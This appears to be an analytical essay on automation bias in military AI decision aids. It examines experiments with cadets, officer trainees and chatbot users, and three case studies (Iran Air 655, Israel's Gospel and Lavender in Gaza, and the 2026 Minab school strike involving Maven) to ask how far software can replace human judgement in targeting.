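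So the 44 to 45 percent figure is weak evidence of how often people reject good advice, and the similarity between the groups is weak evidence that they are equally averse. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The problem doesn't affect the counts of wrong advice followed, because those include only cases where someone changed their answer.

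### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have protected the cadets, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Several other explanations are possible.

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that most people's knowledge of AI probably hadn't changed much either, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the later date. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public.

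The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice, so following it is weak evidence of bias. Skill, as measured by practice scores, had no significant effect in the regression. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a score based on five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

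A person's background in AI did not predict errors in the regression either, although one would expect more background to mean fewer errors if learning about AI had protected the cadets. But the model appears to test only for a steady rise or fall. If over-reliance first increases with knowledge and then decreases, as the earlier survey suggests, the two trends could cancel out and the model would miss both. The results therefore don't show whether training in AI helps, so they can't be used to justify a course.

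The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets made no significant distinction between human and AI advisers. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the description as a sign of good calibration. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which a vendor could also make.

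The cadets' advantage may not carry over to an accurate aid either. The advice was right only half the time, so anyone who could identify the aircraft did best to ignore it. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has received fifty correct recommendations in a row has good reason to trust the next one, but is also less likely to notice if it is wrong.

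### Labels on a gunner's screen

In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues had 81 officer trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner who operates a remote weapon from a shelter to protect teammates on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past one of these teammates. Trainees could shoot by moving a crosshair over the stranger and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

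In one series of clips, the stranger wore civilian or military clothing and held a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips also showed boxes and labels like those from object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the orders and international humanitarian law. For example, a trainee should shoot somebody who aims a rifle, but not somebody who holds up a camera.

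Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. The trainees seemed to trust what they saw for themselves. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about decision aids both assume that people will pay attention to the aids.

But "no significant effect" leaves room for a large one. The published model gives its results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct decision. For the higher-resolution clips with the rifle or camera, it estimates an effect of 0.00 for correct labels and 0.14 for no labels, each with a standard error of 0.21. The coding suggests that the effects of the three conditions add up to zero, which makes the effect of incorrect labels −0.14. The estimated difference between correct and incorrect labels is then

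0.00 − (−0.14) = 0.14.

The standard error of this difference depends on how the two estimates vary together, which Dobos and colleagues don't report. If roughly equal numbers of decisions fell under each condition, it is about √3 × 0.21, or 0.36. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore approximately

0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.36, or −0.57 to 0.85.

The interval means that the odds of a correct decision with correct labels could be anywhere from 0.57 to 2.3 times the odds with incorrect labels. The model's average rate of correct decisions in these clips is about 70 percent. At the upper end of the interval, trainees would decide correctly about 60 percent of the time with incorrect labels and 78 percent with correct ones, a difference large enough to matter to a commander. At the lower end, correct labels would make decisions worse.

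The estimate is even less precise for the lower-resolution clips, where one might expect labels to matter most. The same calculation gives a ratio between about 0.3 and 2.1. In the higher-resolution clips with the phone or gun, the trainees already decided correctly about 95 percent of the time, so correct labels could not improve their decisions much.

The trainees sometimes made mistakes when they trusted their own eyes. The model's coefficients imply that, in the higher-resolution clips, they made the correct decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he had a camera, which means they shot him in roughly seven out of ten camera cases. Dobos and colleagues describe the correct decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes in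 these clips, but the experiment detected no benefit from them.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have discounted the labels because the researchers had warned them that some could be wrong. They also think people may be more comfortable relying on their own senses, which they have used all their lives, than on a new tool, even one they accept is accurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the warning was responsible, it seems to have kept the trainees from being misled by wrong labels only because it made them ignore all the labels.

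The gunner could also see the stranger directly, while the approver in the warehouse case sees a page that other people and programs have prepared. The West Point analysis has a similar limit. Kahn and colleagues did not count the harder rounds because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice. An approver who cannot go back to the original images is in much the same position as participants in those rounds.

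### Wrong answers and time limits

People follow wrong advice far more often in some civilian experiments. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

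In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, against 65 for people working alone), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

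The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. People working alone got only 46 percent of the puzzles right, and many participants would have given the chatbot's wrong answer without seeing it. Its effect on accuracy is a better measure. Participants with access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers got 31.5 percent right, about 14 percentage points less than people working alone. If the wrong answers did harm only when participants consulted the chatbot, they lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 points, which is still a large effect. Correct answers raised accuracy by 25 points across all puzzles.

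The second experiment tested time pressure. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people with a time limit followed wrong answers 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for people without one. They followed correct answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people without a limit. The experiment found no reliable evidence that hurrying made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

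Gupta (2026) gives a different impression of this experiment in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in The Stanford Daily, writing that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that users would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. That figure comes from Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of their three experiments. It compares people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, and leaves out people who rejected it but gave another wrong answer. Time pressure lowered the share of people who rejected the answer and solved the puzzle by about 12 percentage points, and raised the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong by about 8.

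The odds on that measure tripled, although the confidence interval is very wide, from 1.03 to 9.88. But most of the change came from people who lacked the time to find the right answer, not from more people accepting the wrong one. An approver who doubts a target can refuse it without finding a better one, so the rate at which people follow wrong advice is more relevant to a strike decision. The time limit did not measurably increase that rate.

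Time pressure did make people worse at solving the puzzles on their own. Without the chatbot, participants got 47 percent right when they had unlimited time and 33 percent when they had 30 seconds. This makes even a mediocre aid more attractive when time is short. Under the time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 71 percent right when its answers were correct and 12 percent when they were wrong. If a is the share of its answers that are correct, their expected accuracy is 71a + 12(1 − a), which is higher than 33 percent when a is above about 36 percent. Without a time limit, the corresponding figures were 80 and 20 percent, so the chatbot had to be right more than about 45 percent of the time to improve on the 47 percent that participants got without it.

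These break-even points are rough, because the regular users had chosen to consult the chatbot and may differ from other people. They also weight all mistakes equally, which a staff choosing targets shouldn't do. But they show how an armed force that speeds up its decisions can create a need for the aid. It may then credit the aid with improving decisions that the hurry had made worse.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because the whole group received both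 the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Immediate feedback is rare in targeting, where a staff may wait days to learn what was in a building, or may never find out.

Design differences may explain why people followed wrong advice so much more often in Shaw and Nave's experiment than in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment. Kahn and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably made them reluctant to switch. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had thought about the puzzle, and those who asked may have been the ones who wanted help. The chatbot also gave reasons, while the aircraft adviser gave only a verdict. A one-page target brief resembles the chatbot's answer in that the approver reads a recommendation and its justification before forming her own view.

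### What officers say they trust

The armed forces want to know what would make officers trust an aid, and some researchers have asked them. In October 2023 Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, so a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters even if respondents couldn't say so themselves. In a Modern War Institute essay about his research on service members' trust, Lushenko describes varying nine attributes, which covered how a force uses the technology, what results it brings and who oversees it.

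The officers trusted AI in strategic decisions more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise and remained under some human control. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Answers differed slightly by rank. Lushenko (2024) reported in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent.

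Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers make distinctions when they fill in a survey, but they don't establish how officers behave. An officer can sincerely say that AI needs human control and still accept a wrong label from it when tired. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. He acknowledges that this expectation may be mistaken, and that officers may also express trust because their leaders and colleagues expect it of them.

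Behavioural experiments have produced mixed results on whether people's stated trust in AI predicts how often they follow its wrong advice. The West Point cadets scored almost the same as the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they followed wrong advice much less often. In Kahn and colleagues' regression, these scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were considerably more likely to follow its wrong answers. Attitudes may matter more when people can choose whether to consult an aid, as they could in the puzzle experiments. Either way, a commander can't assume that a staff officer who sounds sceptical will catch an aid's errors.

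Some of the features that led the officers to trust a system also have little to do with whether a particular recommendation is right. International oversight may be a good reason to accept a system in general, but it doesn't help an approver determine whether the tubes on the truck are rockets. If oversight makes her less inclined to check, her trust has become less well calibrated.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

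None of these studies put participants under real stress. A time limit on a puzzle is much less stressful than a command post under fire, where a delay might get soldiers killed and an error might kill a family. Participants also didn't have to work through the night or face an investigation afterwards. Real consequences might make people more careful, as small payments and feedback seem to have done in the puzzle experiment, but fear and exhaustion might make them less careful. These results don't show which effect would be stronger, so the rates at which cadets or online volunteers followed wrong advice are not estimates of how often people would follow it in war.

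Ten aircraft or twelve clips also gave participants too little time to build the trust that comes from months of mostly correct recommendations. Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good aid, and people find it harder to stay alert for a wrong recommendation that comes once in every hundred than for one that comes every other time.

The studies left errors of omission almost entirely untested. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not measure them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In the Australian experiment, the clips without labels showed how trainees decided with no aid, but not what happens when people expect an aid to warn them and it doesn't. This is a serious gap for civilian protection, because staff may assume that an unmarked building is empty.

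The behavioural experiments also left out rank and had participants decide alone, whereas a headquarters divides the work among analysts, lawyers and commanders. Several people may catch an error that one would miss, or each may assume that somebody else has checked. A junior analyst who doubts a recommendation may also keep quiet if a general has praised the software. The cadets and trainees had not yet held command, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their study with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and late-career officers.

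They also recommend experiments with teams, because over-reliance may come from an organisation's rules. If standing procedures tell analysts to accept any label above a certain score, an analyst who accepts a wrong one is following orders. A test of that analyst's personal judgement could show no automation bias, even though the headquarters was relying on the software far more than its accuracy warranted.

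## Three cases: Iran Air 655, Gaza and the Minab school

Real attacks involve the fear, rank and consequences that the experiments left out. They are also harder to study, because nobody controls the conditions and the people who know most may have reasons to keep quiet. The evidence on these three cases is uneven. The US Navy published a detailed inquiry into the shooting down of Iran Air 655. Most of what is known about Israel's use of AI in Gaza comes from anonymous officers, whose account the Israeli military disputes. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the Minab strike, but officials have described it to journalists.

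### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, combined radar returns and radio signals into a track for each aircraft, which the crew followed on screens in a windowless room.

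The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off and had reached about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. Its transponder, a radio that answers identification signals, had sent only the kind of code airliners use. But several crew members remembered the aircraft descending and speeding up, and one operator had reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

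To read an aircraft's transponder, an operator placed a marker over the aircraft on his screen, and the system received replies from that spot. The marker didn't move with the aircraft. The investigators thought the operator had probably left it over the airfield after the airliner flew away, so the system picked up the code from a military plane on the ground.

The reported descent is more puzzling, since the investigators found no fault in the system. They suggested that stress and the early report of a fighter had led crew members to distort what they read without realising it, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". Later analysts proposed another explanation, though neither has been proved. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number when it merged its data with a nearby ship's, so anyone who looked up the old number may have read the altitude of a different aircraft.

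The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. A crew member looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it; the plane had left almost half an hour late. Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

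The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. To some extent the case is an argument for trusting machines more, because the system had the correct altitude and the crew reported a different one. But the misleading code also came from the ship's equipment, which gave no clear sign that the reply came from the airfield. The large displays in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so he depended on people who read it off smaller screens and called it out to him. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changes to the displays.

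The United States expressed regret but held that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Iran called the attack unlawful and took the case to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote in 1989 that he had followed the same aircraft and had not thought it a threat. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which the Pentagon had not disclosed in 1988. The Aegis recordings do not establish what each person on the Vincennes saw or understood, and the crew's memories conflict.

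### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military used several decision aids in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and equipment as targets, while Lavender scores people by their phone use and contacts and lists individuals. The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* and its sister publication Local Call. The two publications shared the testimony with The Guardian, which also published it in April 2024.

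Gospel's main attraction was speed. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the military until January 2023, said that the target division using it had produced 100 targets a day in the fighting of May 2021, up from 50 per year previously, and that Israel had attacked half of them. That would be about 550 targets attacked over the 11-day war. By another count, Gospel produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck. Kochavi may have included targets that analysts found by other means, but the gap is a reason to treat the usual claims about Gospel's output with caution. In December 2023 the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza since the war began that October, but NPR noted that it was unclear how many of them Gospel had proposed.

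Gospel's training data also had a flaw, according to a report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank. The system had data on things that analysts had judged to be targets, but not on things they had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded those records. A classifier trained this way has few examples from which to learn the difference between a command post and a building that resembles one. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected the problem.

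According to the six officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved it for wide use after checking a sample and finding that about 90 percent of the names were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were listed wrongly. The published accounts don't explain how the checkers chose the sample or what they counted as membership, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

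One officer told *The Guardian* that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval. At that rate, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers told *+972* that the main check was whether the target was a man. Twenty seconds is enough for that check, but hardly enough to find out why the software had flagged him. Another officer defended the practice, saying that nobody can investigate every junior militant in wartime and that one has to accept the software's margin of error.

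The officers also said the military would accept killing up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant, and more than 100 to kill some senior commanders. Staff often planned strikes on men at home, where they were easier to find, and used unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were scarce.

These limits probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. Suppose ten strikes on suspected junior members each kill 15 bystanders, and one of the ten men is not a member. The strikes kill 151 civilians, including the man who was wrongly identified. A perfect list would prevent one strike and save 16 of them. The other 135 would still die in strikes on men the software had identified correctly. The limits were maximums, so many strikes will have killed fewer people, but even at three bystanders per strike, a perfect list would save only 4 of 31 civilians.

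The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described what the officers called Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and the military's further restrictions.

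The accounts may disagree partly because practice differs from the rules. A directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure reduce to 20 seconds. The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. An officer who led data science in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that used known members of a group to find the rest, in a February 2023 talk that The Guardian later reported. He said that people still made the decisions. His talk supports the claim that such a tool existed, but not the claims about how staff used it in the war.

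Other reporting emphasizes commanders' choices. An officer told *+972* that on days when too few men scored high enough to be attacked, the staff lowered the threshold. When they used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the software also flagged police officers and civil defence workers. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that, according to a soldier, Lavender's predictions needed confirmation from two human sources before the war but only one after it began. The New York Times reported the same month that an order issued on October 7 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said they remained lawful.

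If these reports are right, people set the threshold, decided how much confirmation was needed and how many deaths were acceptable, and relaxed all three limits under pressure for more targets. It is therefore misleading to describe Lavender as a machine that decided whom to kill. But the software may have made it easier to relax the limits. A commander who lowers the threshold needs a long list of more names, and human analysts alone could hardly have supplied one. The military has published neither Lavender's scores nor its own strike records, so outsiders can't calculate how many people died because of a wrong entry or how often an analyst rejected one.

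### How the Minab school became a target

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. In it, officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry describe many small failures and missed chances to stop the strike.

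The first failure was an outdated record in the database American planners used, which still classified the school as a military facility. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that still had a naval base next door. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the wall between the school and the base was built some time between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images show that the separate walls and entrances were finished by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

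According to the Los Angeles Times, at least one American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The United States therefore had information that contradicted the site's classification, but no automatic process linked the two.

As it prepared for the war, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, relying largely on Bloomberg's reporting, says that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Even if 99.5 percent of the records behind a list that long were right, about five targets would be wrong.

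Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets. According to Bloomberg, it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists to minutes, from hours in earlier conflicts.

The site then went through human reviews, which normally involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Several reviews offer much less protection than they appear to if every reviewer starts from the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of catching a wrong entry. If they work independently, a wrong entry gets past all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5 to the power of 5). If they all rely on the same record and none of them checks it against other evidence, the four later reviews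 add nothing to the first.

A civilian-harm team might have checked the target more closely. These specialists map where civilians live and work around a target and suggest ways to attack it that put them at less risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the team at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, from ten people to one. According to the officials, no such specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

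Finally, the officials said that some of the command's staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this. Their mistake resembles an error of omission, but it may be worse, since nobody has shown that Maven was supposed to give such warnings. An officer who thinks the software has checked the date of a record has less reason to check it herself, and she will take the lack of a warning to mean that the record is current.

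### The number of dead

Published counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, gives the most detailed count: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 in total. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

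Other figures are higher. In June, the Associated Press gave more than 165 (WTOP News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Military Times gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Copp and Robertson's *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* gave more than 170, and Hindustan Times' *Why are senators threatening Pete Hegseth's budget?* gave at least 175, both citing Iranian officials.

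The counts of 156 and 157 are probably more accurate, because one of them breaks the total down by group and both are later than most of the higher figures. But the discrepancy is unresolved, and an Iranian justice official still spoke of 168 dead in Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. According to the same article, UN experts first reported at least 165 dead schoolgirls. EFE's list contradicts the description of the dead as schoolgirls, because 73 of the 120 dead pupils on it are boys.

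### Competing explanations of the strike

Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", Military Times reported in the spring. They pointed to outdated data that people had compiled and fed to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, agreed that AI was not the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes.

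Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said they had already caught some anomalies.

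These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officials who described the inquiry agree with the former officials that the classification came from an outdated record, and they don't accuse Palantir of breaking its contract. They say staff trusted Maven to do something it may never have been meant to do, which can be true even if the software worked as designed. Palantir's new functions suggest that software could have checked for this kind of error before the strike, though they don't prove that the old version was defective.

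Outdated records also caused wrong strikes before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because target planners had misidentified the building, and the databases they used to check it didn't show the embassy's current address. So the Minab school might have been hit even without AI. But Maven helped make a faster process possible, and a slower one with fewer targets would have given someone more time to check a recent satellite image.

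No published source establishes that AI chose the school, as the New Indian Express points out. Bloomberg's wording shows that the site was on a list of recommendations that staff produced with Maven, but not whether an algorithm or an officer put it high on that list. If Military Times is right that Maven used the language model Claude to draft a legal justification for each strike, there should be one for Minab. It would show what reviewers thought they were approving, but no published account describes it.

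The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran emphasised verification. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, which does not mean that they knew it was a school. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had been reckless because it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway.

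The finding of recklessness is hard to reconcile with the account of reviewers who were highly confident that the site was military. If everyone sincerely believed this, it is unclear who was aware of the risk. The mission may have meant that anyone who plans strikes from old records knows that some of the records will be wrong. The mission was also judging a state's conduct, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply to an individual.

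The Straits Times adds that, according to the mission's report, the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. None of the other accounts mentions this. If it is correct, the planners had a more recent reason for the strike than an old classification, and the failure to update the record does not fully explain the strike.

Iran says the attack was deliberate. The descriptions of the Pentagon inquiry don't support this, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", as Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) reported. He had earlier suggested that Iran might have obtained a Tomahawk missile, although Iran is not known to have any.

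### The unreleased inquiry

According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US military had probably hit the school, and a preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a full investigation and, in May, promised Congress transparency.

Reports differ on how far that investigation got. WTOP News wrote in June that it had probably been finished the month before, and officials cited by Bloomberg said it had been all but complete for several months. In July, however, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying the same report in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), said that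 the final phase had not begun. Both accounts could be true if Central Command had finished its part and the wider intelligence review had stalled. That review would be the place to ask why the analyst's note never reached the targeting database.

Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to hand over the report. A Senate bill would withhold 75 percent of Hegseth's travel budget until lawmakers receive the report and other material. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

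Central Command's findings were still unpublished in late November, after the elections, and Hegseth had not explained the strike, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic. That week, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case in which relatives are seeking compensation from the United States, ABC Color reported. Iran also says it has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iranian state television. By comparison, the Pentagon published the Vincennes inquiry within two months of the attack. That inquiry left out important facts, but it included recorded data that outsiders could compare with the crew's story.

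### What the cases share and where they differ

As far as anyone has shown, people authorised the attacks in all three cases, so having a human approver did not prevent the deaths. The approvers usually lacked a fact that somebody else had or could have found. Rogers did not get the correct altitude, though it was in his ship's system, and the reviewers at Central Command did not get the analyst's note from 2019. In Gaza, by the officers' account, 20 seconds left no time to look for such facts.

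The relation between people and software differed in each case. The crew of the Vincennes made reports that contradicted correct altitude data. Staff at Central Command accepted wrong data and assumed that software would catch any mistakes. The officers in Gaza reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and their commanders had accepted this. Teaching officers to be more sceptical of software might therefore have saved the school in Minab. It would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew needed to pay more attention to the recorded altitude, and it would have made little difference in Gaza if the rules still allowed the strikes.

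The reasons for haste also differed. Rogers believed that a fighter was approaching his ship and that he had minutes to save his crew, although his own decisions had helped bring him into the fight. The men on Lavender's list could move, which gave the Israeli staff some reason to hurry, but officers also described constant pressure from their superiors for more targets. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the deadline for checking it came from the decision to hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

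## Whether an aid can replace human judgement

"Judgement" covers several kinds of work, and software may be able to do only some of them. A better display might have prevented the factual mistake on the Vincennes, but no display can show a commander that his limit on civilian deaths is too high.

It helps to split the warehouse decision into four questions. Suppose the staff believe that the warehouse holds thirty rockets and that a family of four lives next door.

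| Question | In the warehouse case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: what is there? | Are the tubes rockets? Who is in the house next door? | Somebody could go in and look |
| Prediction: what will happen? | Will the rockets hit the town? How many neighbours would a strike kill? | Events, but only for the option the commander picks |
| Evaluation: is the harm excessive? | Does destroying the rockets justify the expected deaths next door? | No observation alone, because the answer depends on how much each outcome matters |
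| Commitment: shall we do it? | Does the commander order the strike? | The commander's own decision |

In practice, the factual and evaluative questions overlap. Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of software that analyses how people walk to look for threats. It may flag a civilian with a disability because few people in its training data moved as he does. The label "threat" sounds factual, but it may lead an officer to treat the man as a lawful target. The threshold for a positive identification also reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. So an aid that officially only reports facts can settle part of the evaluation before the commander begins it.

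### Facts and predictions

The case for replacing human judgement with software is strongest on questions of fact and prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules often predict human behaviour at least as well as trained experts do. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared the two, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate than the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6 to 16 percent. Experts on world politics don't seem to do better. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them over about two decades, and simple extrapolation from past trends was more accurate.

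One reason is that a rule gives the same evidence the same weight every time, while people's answers vary with tiredness or the last vivid report they read. If the staff had records of several hundred truck visits to the warehouse, a formula would probably predict tonight's visit better than an officer who remembers the last two.

Meehl himself described the standard objection to relying on a formula. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anybody who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. In the warehouse case, the equivalent could be a phone call in which the owner tells the militia to park its truck elsewhere. But people who are free to override a formula tend to see such exceptions too often, and many of their overrides make the predictions worse. An officer should therefore overrule a good formula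 only when she has a definite new fact, not just a bad feeling.

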